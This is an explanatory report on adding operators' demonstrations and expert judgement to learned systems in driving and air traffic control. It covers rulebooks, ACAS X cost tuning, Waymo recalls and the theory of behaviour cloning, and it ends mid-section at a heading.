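# Combining operators' demonstrations and expert judgement with learned systems in safety-critical mobility

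## What experts know that a learned system lacks

A learned policy is a model, trained on data, that maps what a system observes to what it does next. In an automated car, it maps camera images, laser and radar returns, the car's speed and the intended route to a path to follow or a command to the steering and brakes. In an air traffic control tool, it maps the positions, heights and planned routes of aircraft to an instruction to a pilot. Developers train the model to produce this mapping rather than programming it by hand. Using recorded examples or a simulator, the training procedure adjusts a very large number of values in the model until its outputs score well on some measure. The policy's behaviour therefore depends on the data and the measure, and both may omit things that drivers, pilots, controllers and safety engineers know about their work.

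### Where the planner sits

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the sequence of modules that engineers traditionally used to build an automated car. Perception uses sensor data to detect and classify objects and mark out the drivable area. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's own path and speed for the next few seconds, and control turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. Most of what a skilled driver would call judgement, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, belongs to planning.

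A modular system is comparatively easy to debug, and engineers can replace one part without changing the rest. Its weakness is in the connections between modules. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a perception module can do well on detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that a planner may work from delayed or simplified summaries that omit sensor information. Developers of end-to-end systems try to avoid these problems by training everything from sensor input to driving output for the final driving task. Early versions went straight from a camera image to a steering command. The name is a little misleading today, since many current systems still build maps, object lists or forecasts internally. Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because developers train those internal parts together to improve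 planning.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, uses a design somewhere between modular and end-to-end. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers can train from end to end but that also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory the model proposes. Tesla went further and scrapped its modular code. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that modules had been much easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk. Each man was defending his own company's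 product, but the choice of design does affect how expert knowledge can be added. Engineers can write an expert's rule directly into the code of a modular planner, whereas in an end-to-end system they have to add it through the training data, the score that training tries to raise, or a check outside the model.

### Supervised and driverless vehicles

Safety depends more on the learned policy when no person is supervising it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and the important distinction here is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the car may steer and control its speed, but a person must supervise it throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task while it is engaged. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means they drive themselves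 within restricted areas or conditions, must stop safely on their own if something fails, and need no driver to take over.

The levels describe the role the designers intended for each party, regardless of what happens in practice. A driver who ignores the road while using cruise control is still the driver. Likewise, a Level 4 car can have a safety driver, who watches the automation and takes over when needed. Most developers begin that way. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro tested its robotaxis with a safety operator in the driver's seat from December 2025, ran driverless trials on a closed course in Las Vegas, and then began public-road tests with the seat empty in November 2026.

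The European aviation regulator EASA sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works in a team with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation that runs partly or fully unsupervised. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) places the experimental controllers of Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, between Levels 2 and 3 because they select and carry out actions while a human keeps some power to override them.

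### Who the experts are

A domain expert is a person with professional skill in the task itself. On the road, these experts are safety drivers. Pilots and ship's officers similarly know how their aircraft or ship handles, how the weather will affect it, and when to abandon the plan. Safety engineers have a different skill. They work out how a system could cause harm and whether the protections against it are good enough, and they may never have driven the vehicle professionally.

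Controllers and dispatchers manage a whole network of vehicles. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes how staff in a railway control centre watch the traffic around the clock and reschedule trains after a delay or a defect by changing a train's speed, path or platform. A local change can spread delays across the network, and an emergency may leave only minutes to decide. In air traffic management, planners work on flights months or years ahead, supervisors split or merge sectors of airspace according to traffic and available staff, and tactical controllers instruct aircraft in flight. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, notes that these people are ultimately responsible for operational safety. They also have knowledge that has not been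 given to the AI system. Mussi and colleagues envisage dispatchers checking an AI's rescheduling proposals against operational priorities and context that the system lacks.

Recordings of ordinary motorists are plentiful, but they don't show whether the driving was good. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes six vehicles passing a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, contrary to state law. The bus was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. One of the six vehicles was a Waymo and the other five were passenger vehicles. A policy that had learned only to match the surrounding traffic would have passed the bus too.

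An expert has trained to a standard and can apply it to someone else's work. New controllers at NATS, the British air traffic service, take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises, and instructors grade them on six areas of competence, including safety, planning and communication. As part of Project Bluebird, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues adapted this course for machines (*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, 2026).

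### Why plentiful data fall short

Dangerous events are rare, and their rarity harms learning more than one might expect. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) explains why. Each training step averages over a batch of samples to estimate how to adjust the model's parameters. If only a small share *p* of the samples is safety-critical and the ordinary ones contribute nothing to the estimate on average, the ordinary ones still add noise. Setting every ordinary sample to zero would remove that noise and leave the estimate correct on average. Without this change, the variance is at least 1/*p* times as large, which is a factor of at least a million if one sample in a million is critical.

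The exact factor depends on the assumption that the noise in a sample is unrelated to whether the sample is critical. Liu and Feng think this holds mainly early in training, so the factor of a million should not be taken too literally for a system that already drives well. Knowing which moments matter is still useful, but identifying them is hard. Crashes alone are not enough, because the model also has to learn from near misses in which a vehicle got away safely.

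For *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's researchers ran an automatic filter over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find difficult scenes in categories such as construction zones, cyclists and debris. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected roughly 70% of that, which left 0.03% of the original distance. For *nuReasoning* (2026), another collection of rare driving scenes, experts accepted a much larger share, 81.72%, of the clips that an AI evaluator had marked as difficult enough to send them. The two screens used different criteria, so the percentages do not measure progress from one to the other, but in both cases people made the final decision about which scenes qualified.

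Even a very large fleet will meet few of the worst events. Liu and Feng put the human rate at about one fatal event per 100 million miles, so a fleet that drove only as well as people do would meet about two in 200 million miles. Waymo once relied heavily on manual driving data but now has far more driverless mileage, and it comes close to saying that a big enough fleet will eventually meet everything. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also cites tens of billions of simulated miles a week, and favors letting data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. This is probably right for ordinary driving. But in November 2026, after more than 200 million driverless miles, Waymo lost permission to drive on California's freeways because its cars kept entering active construction zones, one of the categories its own researchers had been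 searching for.

Skill that nobody has quantified is even harder to learn from data. The NATS course requires aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Carvell and colleagues had instructors grade two prototype agents: Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which uses optimisation to search for efficient flight paths. Both received an unsatisfactory grade for safety, although neither ever broke this minimum separation.

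The instructors were applying a stricter idea, which controllers call ensuring separation. A good instruction keeps the aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing more, the pilot responds late or the wind changes. If one aircraft has to climb through the level of another, a controller might first clear it to a level 1,000 feet below the other and stop it there. An agent might instead let it climb because it predicts that the paths will just miss. If the prediction is right, the result is the same, but the agent has left no margin for error. Hawk and Falcon are not learned policies, but a learned policy would have the same problem if its training score counted only losses of separation. NATS teaches this skill and instructors can explain a bad grade, so it is not entirely unspoken, but it lacked a measure that a machine could use.

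Finally, someone has to decide what is acceptable, and accident counts do not settle that. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that none of the Austin school bus incidents under investigation involved a collision, and that Waymo's chief safety officer expressed confidence that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The school district still asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to stand down when there is proof that its software breaks rules that would earn a human driver a ticket. More miles of driving cannot answer this, because Waymo and the district disagree about which comparison matters. In California, the regulator made the decision, finding an "imminent hazard to public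 safety" even though the construction-zone incident it cited on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo may keep testing there with a trained specialist in the car.

### When people can act, and to what end

People can supply knowledge or choose data before a learned system is trained, correct or score what its policy does during training, examine the finished system before release, and help or overrule it in operation.

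Waymo's work on school buses uses human input at all of these stages. Before training, the company met the Austin school district in December 2025 to review the collection of data on the buses' light patterns. During training, an automated critic flags poor driving, and human engineers concentrate on the most complex cases. Before release, the company considers expert judgement alongside its test results when deciding whether to deploy. In operation, the cars can call on remote assistance from a person who gives information or advice but does not steer. On 12 January, the Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove on.

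Project Bluebird is the air traffic counterpart. Before development, controllers and instructors decided in a year of workshops what the agents should be able to do, and Hawk's rules came from interviews. During development, the designers can run the agents on about 30 practice exercises as often as they like, and instructors comment on the results. Before any release, the agents are tested on exercises that the designers have not seen. The last stage does not exist yet because air traffic control is still manual. Current tools warn of conflicts and predict flight paths, but do not suggest what to do.

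Expert input could make a system safer by changing what it does. It could also make safety easier to show by giving an assessor something to check behaviour against. That would support a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One benefit does not guarantee the other. Hawk's rules came from experts, so instructors recognised its technique and marked it above Falcon for controlling, yet it still fell short on safety. Human help can also do harm, as the wrong answer in Austin did, or hide a fault. Waymo argues that no amount of supervised driving replaces driverless miles, because people may unconsciously smooth over situations that would have been informative. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but the mechanism is plausible, since a safety driver who brakes early prevents the event that would have exposed the problem. Every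 method, from written rules to remote help, therefore needs to be assessed both for whether it makes the system safer and for whether it makes safety easier to show.

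## Turning expert knowledge into rules and objectives

The most direct way to give a system expert knowledge is to write it down before training begins. But a planner can't use an instructor's advice to leave a cyclist enough room until someone specifies how much room is enough, how the car should measure it, and what the car should do when the road is too narrow. Experts can rarely answer all these questions immediately, because much of their skill has become habit.

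### Drawing the knowledge out

Task analysis breaks a job into goals and steps, and records what information a person uses at each step and what could go wrong. The steps for passing a cyclist would include judging the cyclist's speed, checking for oncoming traffic and deciding where to pull back in. The resulting description is orderly but tends to follow the official procedure, which experienced people often depart from for good reasons.

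Interviews about past critical decisions get closer to those reasons. The interviewer asks an expert to recount one difficult incident, puts the events on a timeline, and then goes back over each decision, asking what the expert noticed, what else they considered, and what a beginner would have missed. People remember more when asked about a real incident than when asked a general question, but they also tidy up the story afterwards, so a recording of the event is a useful check.

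In a scenario walk-through, the expert watches a recorded or simulated situation, and the interviewer pauses it to ask what should happen next. The interviewer can also alter one detail, such as adding an oncoming truck, to see whether the answer changes. This works well for finding a threshold, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to stage. None of these methods yields a finished specification, as the poor safety grade of Project Bluebird's Hawk showed.

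### A veto, a cost or a label

Developers can turn an expert's statement into a hard constraint, which rules out any action that breaks it. For example, a planner might discard every path that runs a red light. No gain in speed or comfort can then outweigh a breach, and an assessor can test directly whether breaches occur. But if every available action breaks some constraint, the planner has nothing left to choose. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for nuTonomy's self-driving cars that treats no outcome as infeasible, because a car facing only bad outcomes must still take the least bad one.

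A cost is a number that the planner adds up and tries to keep low. Unlike a simple veto, it can express degree. Censi and colleagues give the example of a 45 km/h speed limit. If the rule scores 0 for obeying the limit and 1 for breaking it, then once a car has to exceed the limit briefly, slowing down sooner does not improve its score. Scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed, fixes this. The drawback is that someone has to decide how to weigh different costs against each other, such as how many seconds of delay are worth ten centimetres of clearance, and few driving instructors have thought about driving in those terms.

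Experts can also label recorded examples, and developers can train a model to reproduce the labels. This works well for things that people recognise more easily than they define. Cones, a flashing arrow, a parked truck or an officer's raised arm may each mean that a lane is closed, and a written definition would be long and still miss cases. But nobody can inspect the model to see what rule it has learned, so developers have to test it on further examples. They can also combine the approaches by using written rules to choose what a model trains on.

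The form in which expert knowledge is encoded can matter as much as its content. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. Slowing down is a sensible response to many hazards, but for water too deep to drive through, an expert would have asked for a rule that forbids the car to enter.

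### Rules in order of priority

Censi and colleagues try to combine the strictness of a constraint with the flexibility of a cost function. Each rule is a function that scores a whole outcome, including the movements of every other road user. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations. For collisions with people, the score could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can.

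A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranking rule that *x* violates less. When the rules form a single list from most to least important, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie.

The order may also be partial, so regulators could fix the most important priorities and leave the others to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of change never overturn a preference the rulebook already expresses: ranking two rules that had no order between them, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. A company could therefore write one base rulebook and extend it for each country.

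One of their experiments shows how the ranking of rules can change what a car does. They gave the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed. Engineering alone can't settle which choice is right, and Censi and colleagues think that national or global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability, after public debate.

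An invented numerical example illustrates the difference between a priority order and a weighted sum. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road. The developers want at least 1.5 metres of clearance, and they penalise each metre short of that by 10 points, each second over the centre line by 2 points and each second of delay by 0.5 points.

| Way of passing | Clearance shortfall | Time over the line | Delay | Weighted sum |
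|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past within the lane | 0.5 m | 0 s | 0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross the centre line | 0 m | 3 s | 1 s | 6.5 |
| Wait until the road widens | 0 m | 0 s | 20 s | 10.0 |

A planner that minimises the weighted sum squeezes past, although this is the only option that gives the cyclist too little room. If the developers instead rank clearance first, lane-keeping second and delay third, the planner rules out squeezing past because it does worst on clearance. The other two options tie on clearance, but waiting keeps the car in its lane, so the car waits. If delay ranked above lane-keeping, the car would cross the line.

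The developers could fix the sum by raising the penalty for missing clearance above 13 points a metre, so that crossing the line has the lowest total penalty. But the same planner would still squeeze past if the shortfall were only 0.2 metres, because with any finite weight, enough convenience can outweigh a little clearance. The strict order has the opposite fault, because it would keep the car behind the cyclist for an hour to avoid spending one second over the line on an empty road. It also needs the 1.5 metre threshold, without which one extra centimetre of clearance would justify any delay.

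Censi and colleagues deal with the endless wait by adding a rule against being blocked and ranking it above the others. They tested two rankings on a car passing a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked second, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room, but when lane-keeping ranked second, the path stayed inside the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

### Adjusting the costs in ACAS X

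Aviation has a well-documented case of experts adjusting costs over many rounds. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over decades, and by 2010 nobody could give the reasons for some of them. One update took nearly six years although it contained few changes (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013, *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*).

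A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed that TCAS also lacked a rule it needed. TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that TCAS could have prevented the collision by telling the second crew, which was obeying it, to climb instead. Designers later added a rule for that situation.

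ACAS X, the successor that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began researching in 2009, uses a table of numbers instead of the written rules. A computer calculates the table from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, so it isn't a learned policy in the usual sense, but the experts' work is much the same. They set the penalties and then examine the resulting behaviour.

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. Each state records the positions and velocities of the aircraft, and the full problem may need as many as 10 million states. Each action is an instruction to the pilot or no alert at all. The expected cost of action *a* in state *s* is

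*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that the aircraft will be in state *s′* at the next step, and *V*(*s′*) is the lowest expected cost from there onwards. The sum runs over all possible next states. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards one step at a time, storing the action with the lowest expected cost for each state. In 2012 this took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system estimates its state once a second and looks up what to do.

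The calculation can produce sensible behaviour that no expert wrote down. When two aircraft are at almost the same height, it may be best to delay an alert briefly to see which ends up higher, because this avoids an instruction the system would soon have to reverse. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

Holland and colleagues list the events that incur a penalty. The most serious is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Starting, strengthening or reversing an alert also incurs a penalty, as does switching between instructions, while ending an alert earns a small reward. They do not publish the values, so outsiders cannot check how many needless alerts the team would accept to prevent one near mid-air collision.

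The team produced nine versions in fifteen months. They ran each version through millions of simulated encounters based on US radar data and through more than 100,000 recorded ones, and compared it with TCAS. They then ranked the behaviours that needed improvement and changed the costs that affected them. Specialists also examined hundreds of encounters individually. Holland, who led the operational evaluation and tuning, is a commercial pilot and flight instructor.

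| Problem in early versions, compared with TCAS | Change to the costs | Latest version, compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| More alerts that made pilots climb or descend | Higher cost for any alert, plus a cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |
| Nearly five times as many reversals | Higher cost for a reversal, infinite cost for any further one | 65% or 68% fewer (the paper gives both) |
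| 54% more instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | Adjustments to encourage crossing only in encounters that met set criteria | 53% fewer |

Reviewing encounters individually exposed a problem with reversals. In one encounter, the first version reversed its instruction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team decided that a reversal was acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first alert and made that alert unsafe to follow. Otherwise, the first alert should have been different. The infinite cost on further reversals effectively forbids them, so the finished cost function contains both constraints and trade-offs.

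Holland and colleagues measure safety by the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. This ratio was 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, which is 59% lower. This is good evidence that experts can make a system less annoying without making it less safe, but it comes from simulations with a standard model of how pilots respond. The FAA flew a prototype in 2013, and researchers have since used automated search to look for failures that the tuning missed.

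Adjusting costs could not make up for situations missing from the model. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012 issued 38% more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because the optimisation model did not represent those approaches. The developers turned to a separate table to handle them.

### How missing rules surface on the road

The ACAS X team had an older system to compare against and recordings of the relevant encounters. Robotaxi developers have no older system to compare against, and they sometimes discover that a rule is missing or in the wrong order only after cars have broken it in traffic.

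Waymo's school bus recall in December 2025 concerned which of two rules should take priority, staying stopped for a school bus or keeping out of its way. The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car waiting for a stopped school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on. The fault appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others, which altered the effect of a rule that engineers had not changed. Waymo's fix gave priority to staying stopped. By November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

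Something similar happened with construction zones. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, gives two causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo improved the recognition, gave construction zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

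The fix did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more drove into lanes closed off with cones on 9 November.

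A different problem arose on 6 November, when a Waymo tried to get past a rolling police road block on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Californians call this manoeuvre a traffic break, Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. One or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that a crew ahead can remove debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

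California's freeway ban followed on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles says that the incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective action in May, and that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand, because cars had failed to stay stopped for police signals. Waymo had already corrected the second fault when it filed, Rivers reports, but at the end of November its only remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

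A longer list of rules would have prevented only some of this. A rule against entering closed lanes has no effect when the car does not recognise the cones, and better labelled examples are more likely to fix that. Where a car recognised the zone but gave priority to another hazard, the order of the rules was wrong. The traffic break is the clearest candidate for a missing rule, and any highway patrol officer could have supplied it in an interview.

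### Whether the rules ever end

Hogan doubts that developers can think of every question to ask. For example, police who direct traffic suspend the normal rules and make up temporary ones. Developers would have to decide what the car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer. He expects Waymo to discover such cases one at a time and fix each with a recall. Estimates by Censi and colleagues also suggest that much work remains. Their production software had about 15 rules for a limited area, and they thought that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs that might conflict, although sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, as they propose, would settle many conflicts at once.

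The main reply is that people can inspect and test written rules. Waymo could tell NHTSA in one sentence which priority had been wrong in the school bus case, and a police officer or a parent with no knowledge of machine learning can understand and dispute that sentence. Engineers can also run a new rule against old recordings and count how often it would have changed the outcome, much as the ACAS X team did with its costs.

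That reply is sound, but inspecting rules has limits. The proof that new rules preserve existing preferences covers rules added at the bottom of a rulebook, whereas an urgent safety rule usually has to go near the top. Waymo's June fix deliberately reversed some old preferences by moving construction zones above other hazards, and a change like that calls for retesting the whole system. The school bus fault shows that even an unchanged rule needs retesting when the software around it changes. Engineers also can't tell from reading a rule whether the car will recognise when it applies.

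Written rules therefore work best for a short list of serious matters that a system can measure reliably, such as minimum distances and red lights, and less well as a description of driving as a whole. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car. He had no rule for the manoeuvre and relied on what he already knew about police cars with their lights on. Developers can record a driver using that kind of knowledge far more easily than they can write it all out.

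## Recording demonstrations and training on them

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, used as an example for a system to learn from. A driving demonstration pairs the car's sensor readings at each moment with what the driver did next. In behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from such recordings, developers train a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) traces the method back to ALVINN, a neural network from the 1980s that kept a vehicle in its lane. Today's networks are far deeper but work on the same principle.

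### Whose driving to record

A cloned policy inherits its demonstrators' mistakes and can't discover a better strategy than theirs, so developers must choose carefully whom to copy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who acts well except in a random fraction of steps. Once that fraction exceeds roughly one divided by the number of steps in the task, the number of recordings a policy needs to match the expert's best behaviour grows, in the worst case, exponentially with the length of the task. For a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second, the threshold is about one bad decision in 600. Because this is a worst-case result and the paper's experiments use arithmetic problems, it isn't a standard for recruiting drivers, but it is a reason to prefer a few hours of recordings from careful drivers to many hours from careless ones.

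Drivers can also make different choices without any of them being wrong. Half might pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A policy that must give a single answer and is trained to minimise average squared error will steer between the two and hit the obstacle. Newer planners avoid this by proposing several paths. The model in *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which runs in production vehicles in China under a driver's supervision, proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds and selects the one it ranks highest, ten times a second. But each recording still shows only what one driver chose. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) points out that several speeds may suit the same scene, and that a model shown only one of them cannot learn the others.

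The recordings also need to cover the conditions in which developers want the system to work. Data sets vary widely in size. The planner that researchers explained with a tool called CW-Net learned from 80 hours of expert driving, whereas Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used about 60 days of it at Waymo for *ChauffeurNet*. They removed long stretches in which the car stood still. They also removed all highway driving because their model's input reached only 64 metres ahead, so the policy should not be expected to drive on a highway.

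Developers then have to remove bad driving from the recordings. They can use written rules to find recordings in which the driver ran a red light or passed a stopped school bus. But they can easily remove too much. A clip in which a driver drifts towards the kerb and steers back may be one of the few examples of a recovery in the collection, even though it looks like poor driving.

Developers have to keep some recordings out of training so that they can test on them. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, put everything that one vehicle recorded on one day into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test set might have contained near-copies of the training examples.

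### The objective and the test

A policy with adjustable parameters *θ* assigns a probability π*θ*(*a* | *s*) to each action *a* in situation *s*. Given *N* recorded pairs of situation and action, behaviour cloning looks for the parameters that minimise

*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log π*θ*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*)

An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the policy gave the driver's choice a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that choice a probability of 0.01. For quantities such as steering angle, many developers instead minimise the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values.

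The objective does not account for collisions, traffic law or what happens after the action. Squared error penalises a path ten centimetres too close to a cyclist as much as one ten centimetres too far away. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots and vehicles, warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the policy is in control, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the policy then meets.

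Developers therefore also need a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions affect what it encounters next. Bansal and colleagues replayed a recorded drive for eight seconds and then let the policy take over. The simulator calculated where the policy's first action would put the car, redrew the scene from there, and fed it to the policy to get the next action, repeating this until the end of the recording.

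### How small errors grow

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how much worse a policy can do in closed loop than you would expect from its prediction error. Suppose a drive has *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let *ε* be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets.

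Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as the expert would. Over *T* steps the expected number of mistakes in those situations is *Tε*, so the chance of making any mistake at all is at most *Tε*. After the first mistake, the policy may be somewhere that no demonstration covers. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 on every remaining step, which adds at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives

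*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²*ε*

where *J* is the expected total cost, π is the cloned policy and π\* is the expert.

A 60-second drive with 10 decisions a second has 600 steps. If the policy errs once in a thousand decisions, the bound on the added loss is 600² × 0.001 = 360. The maximum loss for the drive is 600, so a policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time is only guaranteed to keep its added loss within 60% of the maximum. If each mistake affected only one step, the added loss would be 0.6.

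Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems reach the bound. In the example above, a policy would reach it by making all its mistakes on the first step, with a probability of 0.6, and never recovering. If the mistakes fell evenly across the drive and none were recoverable, the added cost would be about 149.

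Most small driving errors are recoverable. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake, the added loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps, *T*. This requires the policy to have a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, which recordings of experts don't measure. Their method, DAgger, has an expert say what to do in those situations.

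### What the 2024 result changed

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) asked how many demonstrations a policy needs. They found that the usual answer was too pessimistic in some cases, though they did not overturn the inequality.

The older argument has two parts. With *n* demonstrations, the error per step falls roughly as log|Π|/*n*, where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose among. Putting that into the bound gives an added cost of order *T*² log|Π|/*n*. Foster and colleagues instead consider whether the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole drive. Both are in the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is driving. The extra factor of *T* disappears. If developers train with the logarithmic objective above, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the added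 cost is at most

8*T* log(2|Π|/*δ*)/*n*

Doubling the length of the drive doubles the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total error the same, whereas the older analysis implied that four times as many would be needed.

The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that one of the available policies matches the expert exactly, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, so that |Π| does not grow with *T*. If the expert's actions vary, the worst case is quadratic again.

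Driving networks generally meet the third assumption, but the other two are doubtful. Drivers vary, and they respond to things the car's inputs may omit, such as a distant siren. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that a cloned policy's errors grew strongly with the length of the task when it could not fully represent the expert, and suggests this mismatch may matter more than a shortage of data.

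Steering raises a further problem because a policy will never pick exactly the same angle as an expert, as it can with a chess move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, even in some control systems where small disturbances die out by themselves, the error of a smooth policy without randomness can be larger in operation than in training by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This worst case is avoidable. Foster and colleagues saw no growth with task length for a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, and Simchowitz and colleagues got better results from policies that commit to several actions at a time.

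Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. Together with Foster's result, this suggests choosing demonstrators who respond consistently to any given situation, and recording them in as many different situations as possible.

### Copying the wrong cue

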